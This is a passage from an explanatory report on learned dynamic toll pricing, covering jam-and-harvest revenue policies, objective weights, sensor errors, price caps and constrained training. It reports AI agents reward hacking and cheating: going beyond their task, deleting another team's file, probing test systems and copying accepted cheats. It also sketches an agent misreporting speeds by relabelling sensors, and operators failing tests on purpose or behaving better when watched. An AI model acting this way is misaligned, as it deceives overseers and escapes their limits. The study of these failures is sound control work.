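| Austin, most revenue | $18,740 | 9,618 hours | 3,102 |
| Austin, least travel time | $655 | 4,022 hours | 1,199 |

Free lanes usually have more room than express lanes, so a raw count of cars exaggerates the imbalance on some roads. Another measure, which runs from −1 to 1, compares the number of cars in each set of lanes as a share of the most it could hold. The Dallas revenue policy scored 0.49 and the travel-time policy 0.25. In a separate test run that also scored 0.49, no vehicle entered the express lanes for about the first 38 minutes, and by then the free lanes were heavily congested.

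The express lanes themselves ran well under the revenue policies. Traffic in them was light enough to allow the minimum speed more than 98% of the time, averaged over the length of the lanes. Colorado's federal standard applies only to speeds in the express lanes, so a board that relied on it would have found nothing wrong with a policy that more than doubled everyone's total travel time.

It would be natural to blame machine learning for this, but most of the blame belongs to the goal. Pandey and colleagues compared their policies with a hand-written controller that anyone can read:

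new toll = old toll + P × (vehicles in the express lane − target number)

P sets how strongly the toll reacts. The learned policies beat this rule by up to 9.5% on revenue, or by up to 10.4% on total travel time when that was the goal. On the Austin road, the gains were about 1% on revenue and less than 0.1% on travel time. When Pandey and colleagues tuned the hand-written rule for revenue by lowering its target, it too jammed the free lanes, with an excess of 930 vehicles in Dallas against 987 for the learned policy.

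Revenue and travel time did not conflict everywhere. On the simplest layout, the revenue policy raised $11,890 with 2,934 hours of travel, while the travel-time policy raised $11,706 with 2,894 hours. The free lanes there filled up quickly whatever the toll, so jamming them on purpose would have gained nothing.

Pandey and colleagues then changed the reward for the Dallas road, subtracting $3,000 at the end of the peak if the excess in the free lanes had ever gone above 700 vehicles. Seven of ten training runs produced a policy that stayed under the limit. The best of these policies earned about $2,800, but some randomly generated tolls earned more within the same limit, so training had not found the best policy.

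A penalty works only if it exceeds the gain from jamming. Jamming was worth roughly $1,900 a peak, the difference between $4,718 and $2,800, so it would still have been more profitable with a penalty of $1,500. Methods that enforce a limit throughout training avoid this problem, but they are harder to build.

All of these results come from simulations and depend on how the simulated drivers behave. When Pandey and colleagues tested a trained revenue policy on simulated drivers who chose lanes by a different rule, the policy earned about 40% of the maximum possible revenue.

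### Toll learning since 2019

Those experiments are seven years old, and newer research goes beyond whether a program can learn a toll. *End-to-end differentiable network traffic simulation with dynamic route choice* (2026) makes travel time an easier target to learn by using a simulator that calculates how a small change in any toll would affect the result. A program therefore no longer has to trace delays back to tolls by trial and error. In a test on a city network, optimised tolls cut total travel time by 54.5%, from 1.12 million vehicle-hours to about 510,000. The average toll on each stretch of road was worth about $2. The pattern of tolls resembled perimeter control, in which engineers hold traffic back at the edge of a crowded district.

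In theory, a revenue goal can also be harmless in some places. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) analyses a single bottleneck where people have an alternative to driving through it. The toll that raises the most money leaves no queue. Drivers will accept only so much waiting and tolls combined, and only the tolls bring in money, so an agency raises the most revenue by replacing all of the waiting with tolls. On an express-lane road, however, the agency is selling an escape from the free lanes, and a queue in those lanes raises the price it can charge. Revenue is therefore a riskier goal for express lanes than for a bridge on which everyone pays.

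Other work gives the public goal to a separate program. In *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach* (2026), a simulated ridesharing company uses reinforcement learning to set fares, and public authorities use it to set incentives for public transport. Different versions of the authorities' program are designed to lower the total cost of travel, reduce emissions or increase equity. *Resolving the Mobility-Equity-Emissions Trilemma* (2026) considers similar aims for road tolls. When there are several aims, someone has to decide how much weight to give each one.

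### How one weight changes the best toll

The usual way to combine aims is a weighted sum:

J = a·R − b·D − c·E

Here R is revenue in dollars, D is delay in hours, and E is low-income drivers' loss in dollars, one of many possible measures of equity. The weights a, b and c set how much each counts, and the operator looks for the toll with the highest J.

Suppose a board is choosing between two tolls for a busy hour:

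| Toll | Revenue | Delay | Loss to low-income drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3,000 | 200 hours | $400 |
| $6 | $4,200 | 220 hours | $900 |

With a = 1, b = 20 and c = 1, the $3 toll scores 3,000 − 4,000 − 400 = −1,400 and the $6 toll scores higher, at 4,200 − 4,400 − 900 = −1,100. If the board decides that a dollar lost by a low-income driver should count double, c becomes 2, the scores become −1,800 and −2,000, and the $3 toll scores higher. The two tolls score the same at c = 1.6. Traffic engineers can measure everything in the table, but the board can't use measurements to decide whether c should be above or below 1.6.

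The Dallas simulation contains a reversal of the same kind. The revenue policy took in $4,464 more than the travel-time policy and added 754 hours to drivers' travel time, or $5.92 for each extra hour. If an hour is worth more than that in the reward, the travel-time policy scores higher, and if it is worth less, the revenue policy does. Pandey and colleagues tried weights on either side, equivalent to about $7.55 and $5.70 an hour. (They describe the first as giving up a dollar to save 7.55 hours, which inverts the ratio.) They report that outside this range the best policy is the same as for revenue alone or travel time alone. A board that lowered the value of an hour from $8 to $5 might think it was making a modest adjustment, but it would be switching to the revenue policy and the jam that comes with it.

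The US Department of Transportation's guidance for cost-benefit studies values an hour of travel at around $20. In the Austin simulation, the revenue policy gained only about $3.20 for each hour it added to drivers' travel time. Hardly anybody would defend that exchange in public. A reward based only on revenue is even more extreme because it sets b to zero, but nobody has to defend that value because it is never written down.

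Even if people agree on a value of time, they must still decide whether everyone's time counts equally. If the formula values each hour at what the driver would pay to save it, a rich driver's hour counts for more than a cleaner's. Treating all hours as equal avoids this, but it is also a choice, and it will sometimes slow down people who would gladly have paid for a faster trip.

Revenue is just as awkward. As in the two-road example, the public gains from it only if the money is well spent, and a bus rider and an investor in a toll company will disagree about what counts as well spent. These are ordinary political disagreements about who should give up what. The responsible body should settle them, publish the weights and treat any change to the weights as a new rate, because changing c can alter every toll on the road.

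### Training a planner on a stated idea of welfare

Researchers have tried several more systematic ways to set such goals. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce defined welfare and trained a program to find the taxes that maximise it. Simulated workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. The workers are also learning programs, so they change how much they work when taxes change. The tax-setting program chooses an income tax rate for each bracket at the start of every tax year, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

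The planner's reward was equality multiplied by productivity, with equality based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of how unevenly income is spread. The learned taxes scored 16% higher on this trade-off than economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known tax formula, even though the simulated workers found ways to avoid tax, such as moving income from one year to another.

The main objection is that multiplying equality by output already fixes the trade-off between them. An economy with equality of 0.5 and output of 100 scores 50, while one with equality of 0.8 and output of 60 scores 48, so the richer, less equal economy ranks higher. If the formula squared equality first, the scores would be 25 and about 38, and the ranking would reverse. Zheng and colleagues could show that their planner was good at maximising the formula, but not that the formula was right. The method is still useful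 to a public body that has already decided how to weigh equality against output, because it shows what that decision implies when people respond to it.

### Training a mechanism on votes

Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind let people's votes decide instead. In the experiments for *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), groups of four played an investment game online for real money. One player usually started each round with more coins than the rest. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60% and was then divided among the players according to a rule.

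Suppose a player with 10 coins puts in 5, a player with 4 coins puts in all 4, and the others put in nothing. The fund grows from 9 coins to 14.4. A rule that pays people in proportion to the coins they put in returns 8 to the first player and 6.4 to the second. A rule that pays them in proportion to the share of their own wealth they put in returns 4.8 to the first and 9.6 to the second.

Koster and colleagues recorded how people played and voted, built simulated players from those records, and used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the most votes. New groups of people then tried the learned rule alongside human-designed rules, and a majority preferred the learned one. It rewarded people mostly for the share of their wealth they contributed and gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half of their wealth.

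This is the only one of these methods in which the people affected supply the values. A toll agency could copy it by running two policies in alternate months and asking residents to vote, which would be a repeated version of Stockholm's trial and referendum. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a majority can vote itself benefits at a minority's expense. In their game, the players with less money usually outnumbered the one with more. On a road, the majority might be car owners and the minority bus passengers or the residents of one street. The result also depends heavily on who gets a vote, which no algorithm can settle.

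### Tying a learned regulator to a simple schedule

A third approach starts with a schedule that people can read and lets training change it a little. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) simulates companies that charge different groups different prices for health insurance or credit. A learned regulator taxes each company's profit according to how evenly it serves the groups.

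The starting tax schedule is a straight line. With ten brackets, it rises from 0% for companies in the fairest bracket to 90% for those in the least fair. The regulator's reward is the companies' average profit after tax, multiplied by a measure of how equally the groups take part in the market. Training also subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the learned tax rates and the straight line, so the rates depart from the line only where that raises the reward by more than the penalty.

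Thibodeau and colleagues found that the learned taxes raised fairness by up to 16% compared with an unregulated market and did better on the combined measure than the fixed line. They also proved that the regulator can work on one company at a time. If each of n companies serves any two groups at rates that differ by at most ε, the shares of the two groups that go without insurance or credit differ by at most nε. With a 5-point gap, this limit is 15 points for three companies, but for twenty it is 100 points, the largest difference possible between two shares.

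The reward includes company profits and equal participation, but its weak point is that it omits how much customers pay and what happens to the tax revenue. Companies could charge every group a high price, and the extra profit would raise the reward as long as the groups dropped out at equal rates. Keeping the schedule close to a simple line makes it easier to read but does not correct this problem.

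For tolls, though, the tie to a baseline is probably the most practical of these ideas. A board could debate and publish an ordinary table of prices, and the operator would need a measurable reason for every departure from it. The board would also have to choose a weight for the tie, but that weight is easy to understand. It is how much improvement the board requires before a toll may move a dollar away from the table.

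### Whether anyone could finish the list

All of these methods assume that somebody can eventually write down everything that matters. In *Max* (2020), the legal scholar Edward Parson tests that assumption by imagining an AI with unlimited computing power that runs a whole economy. The version he prefers keeps markets and adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction to cover harms and benefits to other people. A congestion toll is one small part of such a system.

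Parson argues that if Max only corrects problems such as pollution and monopoly, it might not need an explicit definition of social welfare, because it could rely on scientific estimates of harm and on what people would pay to avoid it. The task becomes harder if Max also treats people differently according to things like their wealth, because it then needs a measure of how well off each person is. What people buy is an unreliable guide to this, since they buy things that harm them and that they regret.

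Parson suggests that a society could get close to a full definition by choosing four numbers. These would represent how much it dislikes inequality, how much it values the future relative to the present, how cautious it is about risk, and how much it values material consumption relative to things like the environment. He thinks the numbers are simple enough for a legislature or a jury of randomly chosen citizens to set. Given the stakes, he also advises scepticism about his optimism.

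His biggest worry is capture. Anyone who could slightly change Max's goal would gain enormous power, and the change would be hard to spot because the system would look neutral. Restricting politics to four numbers makes crude favours harder, but turning those numbers into prices takes many technical steps, and lobbyists can try to influence each one. A toll agency faces a smaller version of this problem. Its board may publicly debate the value of an hour while a contractor decides which stretches of road count towards total delay.

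Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make the more pessimistic case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They model a person who cares about many things, all of which draw on the same limited resources, and a machine whose reward includes only some of them. Under fairly broad conditions, the machine improves the things in its reward by taking resources from the rest, and with enough optimisation the person can end up far worse off. The free lanes in the Dallas simulation fit this description well.

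Parson's four numbers would help with trade-offs between aims that someone has already thought of, but they would not have added free-lane traffic to a reward whose author had forgotten it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that outcomes improve if the person can keep revising the reward, which suggests that a responsible body should expect its first list of aims to be wrong and set dates for changing it.

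### Agents that cheat

A language-model agent gets its goal in words, and if the goal forgets to mention traffic jams, a model that has read a great deal about traffic presumably still knows that nobody wants one. But agents sometimes break rules that they have read. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, classifies behaviour as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something that the rules explicitly prohibit. The jam-and-harvest policies did neither, because they pursued exactly the goal they had.

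Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% around Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%.

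Clear instructions reduce cheating but don't reliably end it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity puzzles and found that increasingly strict warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system.

In other cases the rule was unclear. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra to show its own ability at chess, and Astra used a chess program in all 20 games. When "own ability" was defined as relying on its own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. This small test suggests that a vague mandate will produce some behaviour that looks like cheating but is really a misunderstanding.

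Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When the shared record of earlier work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Cheating could spread the same way in a toll agency that had one agent for each highway and a common log of what worked.

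None of these tests involved setting a price, and nobody has counted the opportunities to cheat on a toll road, which are different. Gray Swan's figures therefore do not mean that an agent would corrupt 62.8% of tolls, or that GPT-6.2 Astra would corrupt fewer than 1%. They do show that rates differ greatly between models, and that even a low rate can lead to repeated failures. The agent in the Budapest simulation revised its settings every six hours, or 1,460 times a year. At a rate of 0.8%, about 12 of those revisions would be bad.

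In pricing, cheating would probably look like a clerical decision. An agent that had to meet a speed target might classify a sensor on a slow stretch of road as faulty, or change the hours that count as the peak. Reported speeds would then rise with no change in traffic. A responsible body can make this much harder by taking its speed figures from sensors and software that the agent has no permission to change.

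## How a price is computed and kept within limits

Most dynamic tolls come from a short formula applied to data from roadside sensors. For example, Alshayeb, Stevanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Accurate Detection of Freeway Traffic Conditions on the Dynamic Pricing*, describe the formula that Florida's transport department used in 2017 for the express lanes on Interstate 95 near Miami. They rebuilt it in a spreadsheet that produced exactly the tolls drivers had seen on the signs during the two days they studied.

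### From sensor to sign

Microwave sensors every half mile record how many vehicles pass and how fast they are going. Every 15 minutes, the program throws out invalid readings and calculates the density, which is the number of vehicles on each mile of each lane:

density = (vehicles counted in 15 minutes × 4) / (average speed × number of lanes)

Suppose 775 vehicles pass in 15 minutes on two lanes, at an average of 50 miles an hour. That is 3,100 vehicles an hour, and 3,100 / (50 × 2) gives a density of 31 vehicles per mile per lane. The program uses density instead of a count alone because a low count can mean either an empty road or a jam.

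The program then looks in a table for the current density and the change since the last interval, and finds an amount to add to the previous toll or subtract from it. Finally, it checks the result against the lowest and highest toll allowed at that density. These were the limits on a 4.5-mile northbound stretch:

| Vehicles per mile per lane | Lowest toll | Highest toll |
|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
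| 19–26 | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| 27–35 | $0.75 | $2.00 |
| 36–45 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 46–60 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

If the last toll was $1.75 and the adjustment is 50 cents, the sum is $2.25. The maximum at the current density of 33 is $2.00, so the sign shows $2.00.

The adjustments go out of date as traffic grows. *Managed Lane Operations* (Yin, Washburn and colleagues, 2012), a study for the same department, advised updating them whenever demand on the road changed, and tested a search program that could do this without trial and error. In simulations, the tuned adjustments worked about as well as the existing ones. A fixed schedule could match the dynamic toll if demand was predictable and engineers had fitted the schedule to it, but the dynamic toll worked better when demand varied. Yin and colleagues estimated that this advantage justified spending an extra $1.0 million to $3.4 million, depending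 on the value of drivers' time.

A driver on I-95 pays the toll shown on the sign at the entrance, or less if the toll falls after that. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Dynamic Tolling on I-4 Express* (2025) promises the same in Orlando. This rule protects drivers from an increase during a trip, but not from a sign that was wrong when they passed it.

### What a faulty sensor does to the toll

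A simplified version of the I-95 table shows how an error grows on its way to the sign. Instead of adjusting the previous toll, suppose the program drew a straight line across the row for densities of 27 to 35:

toll = $0.75 + $1.25 × (density − 27) / 8

A density of 31 is halfway along the row, so the toll is about $1.38. If the sensors read 10% high, the program uses a density of 34.1 and charges about $1.86, an overcharge of 35%. The error grows because the toll rises steeply with density in this range. One extra vehicle per mile increases density by 3% but adds 16 cents, or 11%, to the toll. On a quiet road with a density of 15, the same sensor error would leave the toll at $0.50.

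The actual formula responds less sharply because it adjusts the previous toll in steps. To measure how much less, Alshayeb and colleagues corrupted sensor records from 17 February and 23 March 2017, between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m., in dozens of ways. In some runs every sensor counted 5, 10, 15 or 20% too high or too low, in others some sensors stopped working, and in others failures and errors were combined at random. Whenever they changed a count, they also changed the speed to one that would normally go with it, so that the bad data looked plausible.

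On the southbound side, which used four sensors, some of the results were as follows:

| What went wrong | Tolls on 17 February | Tolls on 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $18,394 | $25,548 |
| All sensors count 10% low | $17,763 (−3%) | $24,135 (−6%) |
| All sensors count 10% high | $19,075 (+4%) | $26,667 (+4%) |
| All sensors count 20% high | $22,061 (+20%) | $27,297 (+7%) |
| Three of the four sensors fail | $23,722 (+29%) | $24,019 (−6%) |
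| All four fail and a fixed schedule applies | $19,659 (+7%) | $20,170 (−21%) |

Over a whole day, a 10% overcount raised revenue by about 4%, far less than the 35% that the straight line gives for one busy 15-minute period. The calculation assumes that traffic stays the same whatever the toll. In reality, a toll that was too high would have deterred some drivers, so the figures measure the error in the prices rather than the agency's gain or loss in revenue.

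Losing sensors did more damage than miscounting. In the worst random combination for 23 March, only one sensor was left and it miscounted, so the day's tolls came to $13,999 instead of $25,548. Alshayeb and colleagues suggest that the number of working sensors may matter more than the accuracy of each one. In actual operation, the southbound formula ran on only two or three sensors for four months of 2017.

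The northbound side was much less sensitive. A 10% overcount added $165 to the $13,425 collected on the busier day and nothing on the other day, because density seldom reached the level at which the toll starts to rise.

Alshayeb and colleagues conclude that errors above 10% should concern toll authorities. Florida and Texas already require their sensors to measure volume and speed with at least 90% accuracy, so a sensor that only just meets the specification is right at that threshold. The last row of the table shows that the fixed schedule, which takes over when every sensor fails, was too high on one day and much too low on the other. The researchers suspect that it was out of date, so updating it may be a cheaper improvement than installing more accurate sensors.

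The effect of a bad reading is harder to predict with a learned policy. The I-95 table has visible flat stretches that absorb small errors, but a neural network has them only if training produces them or an engineer builds them in. The toll simulations by Pandey and colleagues added random error to the vehicle counts, which prepares a policy for noise but not for a sensor that always reads 10% high. Engineers can repeat the Florida experiment on any learned policy by feeding it corrupted records and comparing the tolls, and a responsible body could reasonably ask for this test before approval.

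### The price band and the step limit

Even a badly wrong calculation does limited harm if the program can't charge more than a published maximum or raise the toll too far at once. On Interstate 70 through central Denver, Colorado's toll agency uses a price band for the maximum and minimum and a step limit for the size of each change. In April 2026, Benton proposed new values for both:

| Setting, for drivers with a transponder | Current | Proposed |
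|---|---|---|
| Lowest toll | $1.55 | $1.65 |
| Highest toll | $6.00 | $7.00 |
| Largest increase or decrease per update | $4.00 | $5.35 |

The proposed step limit would have no effect, because it would let a single update move the toll across the entire new band, which runs from $1.65 to $7.00 and is $5.35 wide. The existing limit of $4.00 is already loose for a band $4.45 wide, but it does prevent the largest jumps.

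It is not clear that anyone meant to remove the limit. The memo's text recommends no change to the maximum increase and decrease, but the table beneath it raises both to $5.35. If the text is right, the step limit stays at $4.00, about three-quarters of the new band. The proposal went to the agency's chief toll operations officer and then to its board for approval. A board member who read only the text would have thought the step limit was not changing.

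A tighter limit gives staff more time to notice a fault. With a step limit of $1, a faulty sensor would need six updates to push the toll from $1.65 to $7.00, which would take nearly half an hour if updates came every five minutes. But the toll would also respond slowly to a real surge in traffic, and the lanes may be jammed by the time it catches up. How often the program updates matters as much as the size of the step. Minnesota's tolls have changed every three minutes and those in Texas every five, so a $1 step allows a much faster climb there than on I-95, which updated every 15 minutes.

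The same memo proposed dynamic tolls of $6 to $9 for the eastbound express lane on I-70 in the mountains west of Denver. The proposed step limit was $3, again as wide as the whole band. On I-25 south of Denver, the proposed bands are only 45 cents wide, so the largest possible mistake is already small and a step limit would add almost nothing.

The published band also understates what some people pay. On I-70 Central, drivers without a transponder pay two and a half times the standard toll, so their maximum would rise from $15.00 to $17.50, and one update could raise their toll by more than $13.

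### The speed rule behind the higher cap

The new minimum toll on I-70 Central is due to inflation, but the extra dollar on the maximum comes from a federal rule that traffic must move at 45 miles an hour or more for at least 90% of the time during weekday peak periods. The rule applies where a state lets drivers pay to use carpool lanes. A state that misses the standard must give the federal government a plan to fix the problem, for example by raising tolls or requiring more passengers in each carpool.

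Westbound traffic on I-70 Central was below 45 miles an hour 5.36% of the time between 4 and 5 p.m. and 8.46% of the time between 5 and 6 p.m. The later hour's figure was up from about 5% a year earlier. All of Colorado's express lanes still met the standard, but Benton wanted to act before this one failed. The case for acting was a little weaker when both hours were counted, because they averaged about 7%. The higher maximum would also apply eastbound, where traffic was that slow at most 1.15% of the time in any hour. The memo doesn't cite slow traffic as a reason for raising the maximum there.

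A cap on tolls can slow traffic in express lanes by keeping the price below the level at which demand matches capacity. Suppose the lanes can carry 1,500 vehicles an hour at full speed, and the number of drivers who want to use them each hour is 2,520 − 150p, where p is the toll in dollars. At $6.80, exactly 1,500 drivers enter. If the toll is capped at $6, 1,620 try to enter, and traffic slows for everyone who paid for a fast trip. The program cannot then both stay within the cap and keep traffic moving at full speed, and only people can decide which requirement should give way.

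Virginia has resolved the conflict in favour of speed. In December 2017 it began charging solo drivers a dynamic toll with no maximum on Interstate 66 inside the Washington Beltway. Within days the toll for the ten-mile trip reached $40, though most drivers paid far less. The toll applied to every lane in the peak direction, so solo drivers had no free lane to use instead. However, carpools travelled free, and solo drivers had previously been banned from the road at those hours. Officials could defend the price as the one that kept traffic flowing, but journalists reported it as a scandal.

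The strongest argument for leaving tolls uncapped is that an agency with a cap will sometimes sell fast trips it can't deliver. WUSF's *I-4 Express lanes in Orlando begin dynamic toll pricing based on traffic* (2025) reports a target of at least 50 miles an hour on those lanes, which is stricter than the federal rule, and the stricter the target, the more often a cap will keep an agency from meeting it. But only a cap limits what drivers pay when a sensor fails or the program is badly designed, and it also lets people plan. The Texas contracts compromise with a soft cap, which the toll may exceed when traffic in the express lanes slows down too much.

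Leaving out the cap is at least defensible for a hand-written formula, since engineers can see what would make the toll rise. It is much riskier for a learned policy. Even a firm cap only limits what each driver pays, and doesn't stop an operator from creating the congestion that makes people willing to pay the toll. The jam-and-harvest policies in the Dallas simulation did this without ever charging more than $4 at any tolling point.

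### Training a policy to respect a limit

Speed is not something the operator sets. It follows from how drivers react to the toll, so a program can't simply refuse to let it fall below 45. One way to build such a limit into a learned policy is constrained training, in which the program looks for the policy that does best among those that keep some harm below a set level:

maximise J subject to C ≤ d

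J is the expected reward, such as revenue per peak period. C is the expected amount of harm, such as the percentage of the peak during which express-lane traffic is slow, and d is the most the responsible body will accept. Training usually handles this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so that the program maximises

J − λ × (C − d)

and by changing the penalty rate λ after each round:

new λ = old λ + η × (C − d), but never below zero

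The number η sets how fast the penalty λ changes. While harm is above the limit, λ rises, which pushes the policy more strongly toward reducing harm. When harm drops below the limit, λ falls.

Suppose selling more trips on a road brings in more money but slows the lanes. Let x be the percentage of peak time with slow traffic, and let the most revenue the operator can earn at each x be 5,000 − 25(x − 16)² dollars. With no limit, the operator would choose x = 16 and earn $5,000. The responsible body sets the limit d at 10, and η is 20. After the first round, λ is 20 × 6 = $120 per percentage point, and the best response is x = 13.6. In the next round, λ rises to $192 and x falls to about 12.2. In the round after that, λ is about $235 and x is about 11.3. The process settles at λ = $300 and x = 10, with revenue of $4,100.

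The final penalty is the extra revenue that allowing one more point of slow time would bring in, roughly $300 per peak. A board can use this figure to see the marginal cost of its speed standard. Computing the penalty also avoids the guesswork of choosing a fixed one, as in the Dallas experiment.

The limit holds only on average, though, because C is an expected value. A policy can satisfy C ≤ 10 if traffic is slow 5% of the time on nine days out of ten and 55% of the time on the tenth. An average constraint suits the federal speed rule, which is itself an average over 180 days, but it would be wrong for a maximum toll. A policy whose tolls average less than $7 could still charge somebody $30, and a driver who reads that the maximum is $7 is entitled to pay no more than that on any day. A policy that meets the average in simulation may also fail to meet it on a real road, where drivers don't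 behave exactly like the simulated ones.

Limits on the toll itself therefore need a hard clip, a few lines of ordinary code that come after the learned policy and overrule it:

upper limit = the smaller of the maximum toll and (last toll + step limit)

lower limit = the larger of the minimum toll and (last toll − step limit)

The sign shows the policy's toll if it lies between the two limits, and the nearer limit otherwise. Suppose the last toll was $3.00, the band is $1.65 to $7.00, and the policy outputs $9.00. With a step limit of $1, the sign shows $4.00. With a step limit of $5.35, it shows $7.00.

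The clip keeps the price within limits however strangely the policy behaves, because it doesn't depend on anything the policy has learned. It should also run during training, since a policy trained without the limits may respond poorly when they take effect. It is useful to log how often the clip changes the price, because if the price is at the maximum most of the time, either the limits or the policy is wrong for the road.

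### A penalty that never stops rising

*Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear test of both methods. It describes a program trained to decide how much power each electric-car charger should deliver. The "prices" are training penalties like λ, not money that anyone is charged. The company running the chargers has bought electricity a day ahead and wants to use what it bought, but the chargers share transformers with nearby homes, and too much charging at once overloads the transformers. The program doesn't know when drivers will leave or how full their batteries are.

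Training rewarded following the purchased amount closely. It penalized overloading the transformers, with the allowed overload set to zero, and sending cars away undercharged. Both penalty rates depended on the latest violation as well as the total of past ones, so they adjust faster than they would under the simple rule for λ.

In a simulated district with 600 charging points, the existing method, in which cars take turns, overloaded the transformers by 3.59 kilowatt-hours a day. The trained program cut this to 0.0017 kilowatt-hours and delivered 16% more energy. It also reduced the share of days with overloads from 77% to 0.4%. At a second site, with 20 charging points on one small transformer, the program nearly eliminated overloads but followed the purchased amount 22% less closely than the old method did.

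Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues then made the task harder by letting the program move each charger at most a quarter of its range from where the old method would have set it. In the 600-point district, turning every charger down as far as this rule allowed would still have left the transformers overloaded. The penalty kept rising towards its ceiling, and overloads continued. On the small site, the penalty was also still rising when training ended, at more than six times its usual level.

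An overload can never be negative, so when the limit is zero, C − d can never be negative either, and the total of past violations can never shrink. It stops growing only if the program finds a way to avoid overload entirely. If no such way exists, more training makes the penalty larger. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a penalty behaving like this is a sign that the target is unattainable rather than difficult.

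Toll agencies could run into the same problem. Suppose that on some future I-70, traffic would be slow 12% of the time even with the toll at its $7 maximum all afternoon. If a policy were trained to meet the 10% standard under that cap, the penalty for missing the standard would keep growing and soon outweigh every other aim. The policy would end up charging $7 whenever that helped speed even slightly. The cap and the speed standard would be incompatible on that road, though the engineers might assume that training needed more time. The right response would be to take the conflict to the board before the policy charges anyone.

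The charging study also tested a hard clip on the small site, a last step that scaled back all the chargers on a transformer whenever their combined demand would exceed its capacity. The clip removed every overload under both the trained program and the old method. It reduced the energy delivered by 0.035% under the trained program and by 1.9% under the old method, because the trained program rarely needed correcting.

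That result somewhat weakens the case for training. With the clip in place, the old turn-taking method caused no overloads and still followed the purchased amount more closely than the trained program, although it left cars slightly less well charged. A public body offered a learned policy should ask how it compares with the old formula plus the same clip, since much of the safety may come from the clip, which would work with either.

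The automatic penalty also did not clearly beat a fixed one. In the large district, penalties set by hand worked just as well, and on the small site a short search found a fixed pair that served drivers better. The automatic version removes the need for that search, but it provides no protection during training. In the early stages the program overloaded transformers in both simulations, which is a good reason to keep this kind of learning off a real grid or road.

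Even the clip relies on measurements of how much electricity nearby homes are using. Without the clip, the share of days with an overload rose from 0.6% to 13.4% when Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues gave the trained program wrong information about one in ten charging points. A maximum toll is more robust than the clip because checking whether a $9 toll exceeds a $7 maximum requires no sensor.

### How much room to give an operator with unknown aims

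This leaves open how wide the band should be. A wide band lets the operator respond to conditions, while a narrow one limits the damage if the operator pursues something other than its mandate. Economists who study delegation have examined the same trade-off for decades in how much freedom companies give their managers. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies delegation theory to AI agents whose aims are uncertain.

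In the model, translated into tolls, the ideal toll changes daily and is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10. The operator knows the ideal toll, but the responsible body doesn't. The operator wants to charge b dollars more than the ideal, perhaps because it cares too much about revenue, and the body isn't sure how large b is. The body can set a maximum toll, and the operator then charges the amount it wants or the maximum, whichever is lower. Each day's loss is the square of the difference between the actual toll and the ideal one, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

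Raising the maximum a little only matters on days when it binds. On some of those days the ideal toll is above the maximum, and a higher maximum helps. On others the ideal toll is below it and only the operator's bias has pushed the price up, so a higher maximum makes things worse. The two effects balance when the squared gap between the maximum and the highest ideal toll equals the average of b². The average of b² is the mean bias squared plus the variance, so

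best maximum = $10 − √(mean bias² + variance of the bias)

This holds as long as no possible bias is larger than the maximum itself.

An operator that always adds $2 should have a maximum of $8. If it is equally likely to add nothing or $4, the mean is still $2 but the variance is 4, and the maximum falls to 10 − √8, or about $7.17. The responsible body should therefore set a lower maximum for an operator whose bias it is less sure of, even when it expects the same bias on average.

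| Operator | Best maximum | Average squared error with no maximum | Average squared error with the best maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds $2 | $8.00 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Adds $0 or $4 | $7.17 | 8.0 | 4.4 |

A fixed toll of $5 would have an average squared error of 8.3. The unpredictable operator is barely better than the fixed toll if it has no maximum, but almost twice as good if it has one.

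Bergemann and colleagues also prove that the responsible body does at least as well by setting a single maximum as by asking the operator about its aims and varying the limit with the answer. An operator with a large bias would give whatever answer led to the loosest limit.

In a related model, testing the operator before setting its limits helps if more capable operators tend to have better aims. An operator can hide an ability by doing badly in a test but can't fake one it lacks, so the body can safely give more freedom to those that pass harder tests, and it does as well as if it had known their aims all along. If more capable operators have worse aims, the tests are useless, because a capable operator can fail on purpose to get the looser limits meant for a weaker one. An agency that plans to widen the price band after a successful trial is assuming that high-performing operators also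 tend to have good aims, which the trial doesn't establish.

The formula lets a board quantify a vague worry. Its staff could pick a sample of moments, work out the toll they would have set at each with full information, and compare it with the toll the operator proposed before any clip. If the proposed toll was too high by $0, $1, $3 and $4 on four occasions, the average squared excess is 6.5, its square root is about $2.55, and the best maximum is $7.45. Four comparisons would be far too few in practice, and an operator that could tell when staff were checking might behave better on those occasions.

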